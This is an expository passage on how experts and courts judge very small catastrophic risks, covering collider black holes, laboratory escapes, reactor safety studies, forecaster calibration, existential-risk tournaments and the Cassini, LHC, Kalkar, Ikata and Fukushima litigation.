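The safety argument also covers the possibility that Hawking radiation does not occur and that black holes made in a collider would be stable. Most would begin with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Cosmic rays would already have made many such black holes, and the charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which still exist. This argument would not apply to a black hole that lost its charge, but the quantum effects that would remove the charge are much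 like those behind Hawking radiation, and it would be odd for one to occur without the other.

Finally, they supposed that black holes were both stable and neutral. Those made by cosmic rays might then fly straight through the Earth, while the LHC could produce some slow enough for the Earth to capture. Their growth would depend on the distance at which extra dimensions start to affect gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's lifetime to grow dangerous. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop them, but astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies at any distance.

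Giddings and Mangano chose the assumption least favourable to safety at each uncertain step, such as the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Their case is much stronger than the 1999 and 2003 arguments because it still holds if Hawking was wrong. The last layer uses well-tested physics at distances far larger than the black hole, and survival bias does not affect it. But the first two layers rely on some of the same quantum principles, so their chances of failure are not independent.

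Johnson was more sceptical, noting that all five members of CERN's safety group, including Mangano, worked in its theory division and that Giddings was expecting a visiting post there. In 2010 John Ellis, who worked on one of the safety reports, called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". Johnson did not infer that the LHC was dangerous, and scientists normally revise an argument when theory changes. However, reviewers who share an employer and the same hopes for an experiment may overlook the same flaw.

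CERN's reports gave no probability of disaster. In a talk, Mangano mentioned a figure below 10^−40, but this was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. If the calculation is sound, the figure measures how strongly the star's survival counts against the danger. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had put the risk at no more than one in 50 million, which matches the ten-year supernova bound for RHIC. When Ellis contacted him, Rees stated that he had never made an estimate. Opponents also took the dispute to court.

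### A laboratory for animal diseases

Estimates of biological risk have differed just as widely, even when the same agency produced them. In 2010, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed its planned National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, a laboratory for studying dangerous livestock diseases. Its figures implied a chance of nearly 70 percent that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and infect animals within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, found serious gaps in the assessment and thought the true risk could well be higher.

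In its second assessment, in 2012, the department estimated the chance at 0.11 percent over the same 50 years, less than one six-hundredth of its first estimate. The two estimates correspond to yearly chances of about one in 42 and one in 45,000.

The building's design had advanced, and better safeguards could account for part of the drop. But a second National Research Council committee traced much of the low figure to its inputs. The department had assumed very low rates of human error without enough evidence, underestimated how much infectious material could escape, and mishandled how one failure makes another more likely. The committee considered the second assessment's methods an improvement but did not accept its probabilities and could not verify many of the results.

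Assumptions about human error and dependence have an especially large effect on the estimate because they enter the calculation repeatedly. If an escape requires three mistakes in a row, dividing the assumed rate of each mistake by ten divides the final estimate by a thousand, which is about the size of the whole gap between the two yearly rates.

### The dispute over pandemic risk

In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk from experiments that make influenza viruses more transmissible. They multiplied the recorded rate of accidental infections in American high-security laboratories, about two per thousand laboratory-years, by a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infected worker would start a wide outbreak. This gave a pandemic risk of about one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory did such work. They estimated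 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had carried out such experiments, replied in 2015 that general accident records did not apply to his laboratory. After allowing for its equipment, training, vaccination and other precautions, he calculated less than one pandemic in about 33 billion years. His figure is between 3 million and 33 million times lower than the estimate he was disputing.

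Most of the gap between the estimates comes from how much they assume the precautions reduce the risk. Seven measures that each cut the risk tenfold would together cut it by a factor of ten million if they worked independently. But a worker who does not realise that a sample is infectious may neglect several at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that Fouchier had little data to support the size of his reductions. Fouchier fairly argued that an average across many laboratories may overstate the risk in a very careful one. His own laboratory's record could not settle the matter, since even ten years without an infection would show only that the yearly rate was below about 30 percent.

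The US government had paused funding for some of this research in October 2014 and commissioned a risk assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon's 2016 report mainly compared the risks of different experiments, partly because data on human error in such laboratories were too poor to support estimates of absolute risk. The government lifted the pause in December 2017.

### The Reactor Safety Study

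The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, whose core-melt estimate was given earlier, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of American nuclear plants. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it for the government. The study's executive summary, written for a general audience, compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

After scientists and members of Congress criticised the study, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. The group praised the use of event trees and fault trees and recommended using them more widely. But it found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, had too little data for some inputs, and had dealt poorly with common-cause failures and human behaviour. The calculations were also so hard to follow that outsiders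 could not easily check them. The group could not say whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low.

In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall accident risk reliable. It continued to accept the method for narrower uses, such as comparing designs. The accident at Three Mile Island ten weeks later showed that the rest of the analysis still had value. The accident began with a minor fault and grew worse through operator error, a kind of sequence that the study had identified as more important than the large pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators.

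### How the errors came to light

The table compares how long each problem took to surface and what could still be done about it.

| Problem | How it surfaced | Time from publication | State of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread Moon bounds for RHIC | Outside physicist | About a year | Approval already given and not reopened |
| Survival bias in the RHIC report | Outside researchers | Six years | Collider had run for five years |
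| Claim that no foreseeable collider could make black holes | New theory | Two years | LHC under construction but not running |
| Weak inputs for the Kansas laboratory | Commissioned reviews | Within months, both times | Main laboratory not yet built |
| Disputed pandemic estimates | Published exchange between scientists | Weeks | Funding already paused |
| Understated uncertainty in the Reactor Safety Study | Commissioned review | Three years | Dozens of reactors already running |

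The Kansas reviews came early because Congress had made construction money depend on them. At Brookhaven, the director chose the reviewers and could accept their report at once, so a critic who raised a valid objection a year later had no formal way to reopen the decision. Kent, and later Ord and colleagues, recommended appointing critics from the start.

New physics overturned the 1999 claim about black holes, and no reviewer could have been expected to come up with it. Anyone who checked the reasoning or questioned the inputs could have found the other problems in the published work. But finding an error rarely led to a better estimate. The Lewis group offered no replacement for the reactor estimate, the Kansas committees gave no probability of their own, and Jaffe and colleagues ultimately relied on theoretical arguments, which they did not try to express as a single probability.

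## Experiments on how well people judge small probabilities

Most of the disputed estimates in the previous section depended on someone's judgement, for example about how much laboratory precautions reduce the risk of infection. Researchers test such judgement by asking people for estimates that can be checked. Nearly all of these tests concern physical quantities, or events with a chance of at least a few percent, so applying their results to a risk of one in a million requires further argument.

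### Ranges that are too narrow

Physicists publish fundamental constants, such as the speed of light, with a margin of error, and later measurements show whether the margin was wide enough. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that the margins were consistently too small. They counted how often new results fell more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old value, which should happen 2 percent of the time if errors follow a normal distribution. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, put the actual share at about 10 to 40 percent. They also review tests in which experts and lay people gave ranges for facts that the researchers could look up. Only 2 percent of the true values should have fallen outside these ranges, but 20 to 45 percent did.

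Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, made a similar comparison with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He divided the difference between paired measurements of the same quantity by their combined standard uncertainty.

| Measurements | Differ by more than 2 standard uncertainties | Differ by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Properties of stable particles | 9.1% | 0.7% |
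| Medical trials | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

In the last three rows, the normal curve is wrong by a factor of about four to eight at two standard uncertainties and by a factor of tens of thousands or more at five. The laboratories in the last row did not know the expected value or one another's results, so selective publication cannot easily explain their poor agreement. In the other fields, prior expectations may have made results agree better than they should.

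Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, meaning they tended to accept untrue claims. An overconfident expert can therefore overstate a risk as well as understate it.

Some groups, such as weather forecasters, do better. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite evidence that forecasters' probabilities of rain match how often it rains, and credit this to practice on many similar events with quick feedback. Forecasters get much less feedback on rare weather. *Radar Maxima* (2025) tested a heavy-rain forecasting system on data from all of 2024, which provided limited evidence about rain above 5 millimetres an hour and less about heavier rain.

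### Widening the range

In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, Shlyakhter (1994) proposed using past errors to correct new estimates. He compared 340 old measurements in particle and nuclear physics with much more precise recent ones. Between 15 and 30 percent of the old values were wrong by more than two reported standard deviations, compared with an expected 5 percent. About 5 percent were wrong by more than four, roughly 700 times as many as the normal curve predicts.

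His method assumes that the true standard deviation is larger than the reported one by an unknown factor. A parameter u controls how large that factor tends to be, and u = 0 means that the reported value is right. When u is at least 1 and x is at least 3, the chance of an error of more than x reported standard deviations is approximately:

e^(−x/(0.7u + 0.6))

Shlyakhter found that u was about 1 for physical and environmental measurements and about 3 for forecasts of population and energy use. The last column of the table applies his values to a structure that fails if a load exceeds its expected size by five reported standard deviations.

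| u | Half-width of a 95 percent range, in reported standard deviations | Chance that the structure fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal distribution) | 1.96 | 2.9 in 10 million |
| 1 (measurements) | 3.8 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3 (forecasts) | about 8 | about 1 in 13 |

If the engineer's margin of error is only as reliable as past physicists' margins were, the failure probability is more than 30,000 times what the normal curve implies.

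One of Shlyakhter's data sets came from a legal dispute. Lawyers had asked for repeat measurements of uranium in the soil around a former weapons plant at Fernald, Ohio, to check whether the original ones were credible. The errors in about 200 pairs of measurements followed much the same pattern as errors in nuclear physics.

He also applied the method to a child's lifetime risk of cancer from benzene in soil. With u = 1, the 95th percentile of the estimate was about 9 in a billion, roughly six times the uncorrected figure. The effect was smaller than in the structural example because the inputs already had wide ranges and he looked only at the 95th percentile.

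The method does not cover the worst errors, because Shlyakhter dropped every case that was off by ten or more standard deviations, to exclude major mistakes in the old measurements. When a very small estimate is unusable, the cause is often a major mistake, such as the omission of lithium-7 reactions from the Castle Bravo yield calculation.

Overconfidence can also discourage further research. If an agency is certain that a chemical's harm cannot exceed its benefit, it will see no value in another study, because no result could change its decision. Hammitt and Shlyakhter show that assuming too narrow a range of possible values makes new information look less valuable in many such problems, though not all.

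### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to give more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. Each expert estimates a set of quantities in their field, often about ten, whose values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a median, a low value they think has a 5 percent chance of being too high, and a high value they think has a 5 percent chance of being too low.

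The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. A separate information score is higher when the expert gives narrower ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. Two true values fall outside the first expert's ranges and six fall outside the second's, in both cases split evenly above and below. Their calibration scores are about 0.83 and 0.002. Even if the second expert's information score is twice as high, the first expert gets more than 200 times the weight.

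In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that had used the method. The weighted combination of experts scored better than a simple average in 32 of them. Robert Clemen had objected in 2008 that such a comparison favours the method if analysts use the same questions to set the weights and to test them. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and tested them on the rest, the weighted combination still scored better in 26 studies. However, its advantage came from narrower ranges, and the simple average was better calibrated on the held-out questions. This difference matters to a safety regulator who is mainly concerned about ranges that are too narrow.

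*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* calls for more use of structured methods for questioning experts about such hazards, which are threats to the survival of humanity or civilisation. Cooke's method could help with the inputs to an estimate of their likelihood, such as the failure rate of a common pump. But ten questions test an expert's 5 percent limits only roughly, and they provide almost no evidence about the same expert's one-in-a-million judgements.

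### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presented the results of a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in short-term forecasting.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the design. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and finally showed everyone other groups' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage.

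The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030, but they could not reward a correct forecast of extinction by 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. The organisers therefore also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and paid them for predicting accurately.

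| Event by 2100 | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years | 10.25% | 4% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about the more extreme outcomes. Clancy calculated that the experts' forecasts for biological threats implied a yearly death rate 20 times higher than the superforecasters' forecasts did, and a yearly extinction risk 140 times higher.

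The medians also hide large differences between individuals. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares the 95th and 5th percentiles of the forecasts, excluding answers of exactly zero. Across four categories of forecast, the 95th percentile was between 66,500 and 489,000 times the 5th. Between 3 and 6 percent of the answers were exactly zero, most of them from superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They also found that participants with lower forecasts of AI risk better predicted other people's long-range forecasts, which the most concerned participants overestimated. This is weak evidence about the risk itself, because people often assume that others think as they do. Someone with an unusual opinion may therefore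 misjudge the majority whether or not the opinion is correct.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But individual participants were no more accurate than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

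The largest errors were about technology. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Both groups also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. These four outcomes were not independent, because faster AI progress in general would explain all of them. If they had been independent, the combined result would have been about 65 times more likely under the experts' probabilities than under the superforecasters'. The experts were further from the truth than the superforecasters, however, on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

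Participants' accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with their forecasts of long-term risk, so it gave no reason to prefer the high or the low estimates of extinction risk.

### How the question changes the answer

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, and the blogger titotal quotes the results in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 percent. In a follow-up survey, members of the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X".

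| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Shown examples and asked for "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

At least one answer in each row must be wrong by a factor of several hundred. The survey changed both the examples and the answer format, so its results cannot show which had more effect. Titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, in which an estimate stays close to a number that the person has just seen or finds natural. People rarely use percentages below 1%, whereas "1 in X" makes them think of lottery odds. Experts who already have a view on the subject may be less susceptible to anchoring than the public.

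Ignorance can also raise an estimate. Titotal imagines a friend who knows little about volcanoes and thinks it humble to give Yellowstone a 5 percent chance of a giant eruption within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower.

Bettors also often overvalue unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns that misjudged probabilities are only one possible cause, and that attitudes to risk or the way a market works can have the same effect. Pooling markets on different subjects can also hide large differences in how closely prices match outcomes.

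Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found that in bets on daily maximum temperatures, unlikely outcomes were overpriced mainly when the day was still some way off. In the last twelve hours, the main error was that likely outcomes were overpriced, by almost ten times as much.

*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) analysed 23 million sports trades on the Kalshi exchange. Prices matched outcomes well midway through a contract's life but not near its end. Combined bets, which paid only if teams in several different games all won, cost more than the product of the separate prices, and the excess grew with the number of games. This held even when the separate prices were accurate, so the excess appears to be a markup on combined bets. Both studies concern probabilities far above one in a million, at which a contract paying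 $1 would be worth a ten-thousandth of a cent.

### Why scoring cannot settle the matter

One unexpected event rarely proves a forecaster wrong. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the example of an expert who sees a 10 percent chance of a pandemic. A pandemic would surprise that expert, but it would not discredit the forecast as it would if the expert had called a pandemic impossible. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together.

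The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happens and zero if it does not. The logarithmic score used here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both measures.

Suppose two forecasters answer 1,000 independent questions. The first always gives a probability of one in 10,000, and the second always gives one in a million. The table shows their total scores.

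| | No event | One event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result if one in 10,000 is right | 90.5% | 9.0% |
| Chance of this result if one in a million is right | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Brier score, one in 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.99981 |
| Brier score, one in a million | 0.000000001 | 0.999998 |
| Logarithmic score, one in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.3 |
| Logarithmic score, one in a million | 0.001 | 13.8 |

Even if the true probability is one in 10,000, the event most likely never occurs, and the second forecaster scores slightly better under both rules. If it occurs once, the Brier scores differ by only about 0.02 percent. The logarithmic scores differ by 4.5, which means the result was about 90 times more probable under the first forecast than under the second.

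The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice for very small probabilities, but it reveals little unless an event occurs. It also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens. Some superforecasters in the tournament assigned zero probability to human extinction, and nobody would be alive to score that forecast if it were wrong.

Both rules give honest forecasters the best score on average. A prize for the best score in a single contest does not reliably reward honesty, because in this example a forecaster who understates the risk a hundredfold would win about nine times out of ten. By the rule of three, researchers would need about 30,000 questions to test a claim of one in 10,000, and about three million to test a claim of one in a million.

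Averaging Brier scores over rare and ordinary events can hide skill at predicting the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers 50 questions with a 50 percent base rate and 50 with a 5 percent base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the other questions scores 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events but is moderately good at the other questions scores about 0.1, and so appears more skilful.

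### From a few percent to one in a million

The evidence on narrow ranges applies directly when an analyst derives a tiny probability from the tail of a range, as in the example of the overloaded structure. Shlyakhter's correction shows how sensitive such an estimate is, but his curve is based on only a few hundred past errors, too few to establish the right value at one in a million.

The good records of weather forecasters and superforecasters don't show that people can judge one-in-a-million events equally well, because nobody gets regular feedback on events that rare. There is also no standard correction for bias, because the bias can go in either direction. Ranges that are too narrow make extreme outcomes look too unlikely, whereas answering in percentages, or choosing a moderate number out of ignorance, can make them look too likely.

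Experts can avoid estimating a very small probability directly by splitting an accident into more common steps, but they can still overlook how the steps depend on one another. Titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low. Titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking the correlation between stages, since a candidate who survives the early ones is more likely to survive the rest.

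## Court cases seeking to stop or punish a risky activity

A judge asked to stop a risky activity depends on the same kinds of expert judgement, and often has only a few days to assess them. In October 1997, NASA was preparing to launch Cassini, a Saturn probe powered by about 33 kilograms of plutonium-238. Six days before the planned launch, two campaign groups asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay it. They feared that an accident at launch, or when the probe swung past the Earth two years later to gain speed, would scatter the plutonium and cause cancer.

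### Cassini and the cost of delay

In *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton* (1997), Judge David Ezra applied the usual test for a preliminary injunction, an order that halts an activity until trial. The groups seeking to stop the launch had to raise serious questions about its legality and show that the balance of hardships tipped sharply in their favour. A stronger case on one point reduced what they had to show on the other.

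The groups claimed that NASA had broken environmental law by misjudging the risk of Cassini. Judge Ezra could ask only whether the agency had taken a "hard look" at the dangers, and he found that it had. NASA had published updated accident analyses in June 1997 (NASA, 1997). The groups replied that NASA had badly underestimated the risk to Challenger and was probably guessing again. Ezra saw this as an assertion about another project, with little bearing on how NASA had studied Cassini.

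Ezra then compared the hardships. NASA estimated the risk of cancer deaths at one in 100,000 for a launch-pad accident and one in a million for an accidental re-entry. Each day of delay would cost NASA $1 million and the Air Force up to $100,000. Missing the main launch period would reduce the scientific return by 1 to 2 percent, and a fuelled rocket left on the pad might leak. He refused the injunction, and Cassini took off on 15 October.

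The judge did not say in his opinion whether the two figures are the chance of an accident, the chance that anyone would die, or the risk to one person. He also gave no number of deaths, so he could not have calculated the expected harm, and in effect he compared a probability with a sum of money. The ruling may still have been right. The groups wanted a ten-day delay, which would not have reduced the risk unless the court later stopped the mission altogether. They had also waited almost two months after NASA's final decision.

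Three days after losing, the groups returned to court with news that a grand jury had indicted people linked to a company over substandard parts used in the rocket and the probe. Ezra refused again, because NASA had spent two years testing or replacing those parts. If NASA had been unable to show this, he wrote, it would have been "a different case". He was therefore willing to question a calculated probability when the evidence concerned a specific fault.

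### The collider suits

The courts that heard suits against the Large Hadron Collider never assessed whether it could make a dangerous black hole. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued CERN and several US agencies in Hawaii. They argued that the agencies should have prepared an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the claim against the agencies in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008) because American involvement was too small to make the collider a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million towards a project costing more than $5 billion, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009).

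*LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* reports that the suit failed again in 2010, this time also because Wagner had shown no "credible threat of harm". That finding concerned his right to sue rather than the physics.

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) explains why other legal routes were just as difficult. Treaties protect CERN from lawsuits in France and Switzerland and require it only to offer some form of arbitration, which apparently nobody had requested. Johnson thought a court in Illinois could claim authority over CERN because a laboratory there would process about an eighth of the collider's data. Even a victory in Hawaii would have brought only a pause while an agency wrote its statement.

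In Germany, a woman argued that her government's failure to oppose the experiments violated her constitutional right to life. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) rejected her complaint as inadmissible because she had not substantiated it. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that the judges found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". They held that a complainant must describe an at least hypothetically conceivable way for the experiment to cause the alleged harm, even if that harm is the destruction of the Earth. They did not accept general distrust of physics as sufficient, because doing so would let people block any research by composing a suitable warning.

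In a later ruling, a court in North Rhine-Westphalia did address the danger and declared it impossible "according to the state of science", as Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports. The court relied on safety reports from 2003 and 2008 by CERN, the organisation whose machine was in dispute. CERN had commissioned the 2008 analysis after a physicist questioned the argument in the 2003 report.

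### Kalkar and the limit of practical reason

In August 1978, the German Constitutional Court set out how much risk citizens must accept. A farmer had challenged the permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, and an administrative court asked the Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act could lawfully allow such reactors. The Constitutional Court had to decide what degree of safety the constitution requires of the law, but did not have to assess the probability of an accident at Kalkar.

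The judges held that a nuclear accident would be so severe that even a remote probability of one triggers the state's duty to protect people. But they reasoned that requiring a law to exclude every danger with absolute certainty would rule out almost any use of technology. The Act met the constitutional standard because it allowed a permit only if current science and technology made such damage practically impossible. If a precaution was scientifically necessary but engineers could not yet build it, the authorities had to refuse the permit. The remaining uncertainty, beyond the limit of "practical reason", came from the limits of human knowledge, and all citizens had to bear it as a socially acceptable burden.

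The "practical reason" standard has no numerical threshold, so an applicant cannot meet it just by calculating a low enough probability. It also becomes stricter as knowledge improves. However, it relies on scientists to identify the accidents worth guarding against. Scientists applying it to the Castle Bravo bomb test would have placed the lithium-7 reaction beyond the limit of practical reason, because nobody had thought of it.

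### The Ikata reactor and Mount Aso

Japanese courts have reached conflicting decisions about what risk society accepts from Unit 3 of the Ikata nuclear plant, which is about 130 kilometres from the volcano Mount Aso. Aso's largest known eruption, roughly 90,000 years ago, produced pyroclastic flows, fast currents of hot gas and rock, that crossed much of the island of Kyushu and reached beyond it. No reactor could withstand such a flow. World Nuclear News' *Court ruling clears way for Ikata 3 restart* reports that the operator, Shikoku Electric, considered a large eruption unlikely during the reactor's operation. One such eruption in 90,000 years would suggest a chance of about one in 2,000 over forty years, but a rate inferred from a single event is very uncertain.

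| Decision | Result | Main reasoning about the volcano |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima High Court, December 2017 | Reactor must stop until 30 September 2018 | The operator had not shown that flows could not reach the plant |
| Hiroshima High Court, September 2018 | Reactor may run | Society accepts the risk of a giant eruption |
| Iwakuni branch of the Yamaguchi District Court, March 2019 | Reactor may run | A big eruption during the reactor's life is improbable |
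| Hiroshima High Court, January 2020 | Reactor must stop | The operator had underestimated the effects of a smaller eruption |
| Hiroshima High Court, March 2021 | Reactor may run | The residents had not shown a concrete danger |

The Japan Times (2018) describes the 2017 order as the first by a Japanese high court to halt a nuclear plant since the Fukushima accident. The judges applied the nuclear regulator's written guidelines rather than replacing the operator's probability with their own. The guidelines required an operator to show that the possibility of an unmanageable eruption was sufficiently small. The judges held that nobody could show this, because volcanologists could not predict the timing or size of an eruption so far ahead. The guidelines then required the operator to assume an eruption as large as the biggest in the past. CNIC, which campaigns against nuclear power, reports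 in *Hiroshima High Court's ruling suspends operations at Ikata Nuclear Power Plant Unit 3* that Shikoku Electric had failed to prove the reactor safe in such an eruption.

The judges suspected that Japanese society tolerated the risk of such eruptions, but they refused to rewrite the guidelines to allow for it. Their reasoning could also have closed other plants. *Uncertain future for nuclear policy after high court ruling* notes that four reactors at Sendai and Genkai lie within 160 kilometres of Aso.

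In March 2018 the regulator's staff said in a note that society accepted the risk of a giant eruption unless there were signs that one was coming. The High Court took much the same view that September. Japan Press Weekly's *Court in reversal okays restart of operations of Ikata NPP No.3 reactor* (2018) reports that a major issue in the case was whether the volcano might erupt on a large scale. The judges reasoned that such eruptions are extremely rare, that the government has no specific plans for them in other areas of life, and that most people do not seem to mind.

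People on Kyushu build homes and hospitals without regard to giant eruptions, but this is poor evidence that they accept the added risk of a reactor nearby. They cannot prevent an eruption, whereas they can choose not to run the reactor. An eruption that buried the island would kill so many people that a reactor accident might add comparatively little to the harm. However, flows that reached Ikata could also spread radioactive material to places that the eruption itself would have spared.

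In January 2020 a different panel accepted that society tolerates the risk of a giant eruption, but did not think this settled the case. It considered the largest eruption short of a giant one and found that Aso could eject three to five times as much material as Shikoku Electric had assumed. NucNet's *Concerns over safety in event of eruption at nearby Mount Aso* reports that Shikoku Electric had also argued it would have enough warning to take precautions. World Nuclear News' *Second injunction keeps Ikata reactor offline* adds that the presiding judge questioned whether the regulator should have approved the restart.

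The March 2021 decision depended on the burden of proof. The court reasoned that judges have no scientific expertise of their own, so when experts disagree, the residents must show a concrete danger. When a risk is this uncertain, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. The operator lost in 2017 because it could not prove that an eruption was sufficiently improbable, and the residents lost in 2021 because they could not prove that one was probable enough. In later suits, district courts in Oita (March 2024), Hiroshima and Matsuyama (both March 2025) also refused to stop the reactor.

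### The tsunami estimates for Fukushima

After an accident, courts know what harm occurred and must decide what people should have expected beforehand. In 2002, a Japanese government body for earthquake research estimated a 20 percent chance that a magnitude 8 earthquake of a type that causes large tsunamis would strike within 30 years somewhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast. It put the chance for any one stretch, such as the sea off Fukushima, at about 6 percent over the same period, or roughly one in 500 per year.

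This probability was not very small, but its credibility was disputed because the estimate assumed that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench, including stretches with no record of one. The body later rated its own confidence in the probability as C, on a scale from A to D.

In 2008, engineers working for TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, used this assessment to calculate that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO's management asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further and built no new defences in the meantime. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the site to about 15 metres above sea level.

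Prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's executives, but a panel of citizens forced a trial. Three former executives faced charges of professional negligence over the deaths of 44 people, many of them hospital patients who died during or after the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019. It reasoned that they could have been sure of preventing the accident only by shutting the plant until new defences were ready, and that the 2002 assessment was not reliable enough to oblige them to shut it. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023, and the Supreme Court did the same in March 2025 for the two defendants who were still alive.

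Shareholders had more success at first. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, then about $95 billion. The court considered the assessment credible enough to require action and found that making the main buildings watertight might have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court reversed this in June 2025, holding that the assessment had not given the executives enough reason to foresee such a tsunami.

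The two district courts judged the same assessment differently partly because a criminal conviction requires stronger proof, and partly because they were considering different precautions. Watertight doors cost far less than closing a power station, so a less reliable warning can justify them. This reasoning follows Learned Hand's formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm. It suggests that a court should identify the precaution at issue before asking whether an estimate was good enough.

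The calculated height of 15.7 metres was also less accurate than it appears in hindsight, because the 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9, released far more energy than the one in the calculation and ruptured a much larger area. In June 2022 the Supreme Court relied on this difference when it rejected evacuees' claims for damages from the state. It held that a sea wall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have kept out the real one.

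### Why Johnson thinks the ordinary legal tests fail

Johnson argues that three ordinary legal tools fail when the alleged harm is extreme and the judge cannot understand the science. His example is the Large Hadron Collider, but parts of his argument also apply to the other cases.

Under the injunction test, the loss of the Earth outweighs any hardship from delaying the Large Hadron Collider, even though a delay would have idled thousands of people and postponed important discoveries. The injunction then depends on whether the plaintiffs have raised serious questions, which a judge may have to decide ten days after the suit begins. Johnson, who had much longer to study the physics, could follow many of the arguments but did not feel able to say which side was right.

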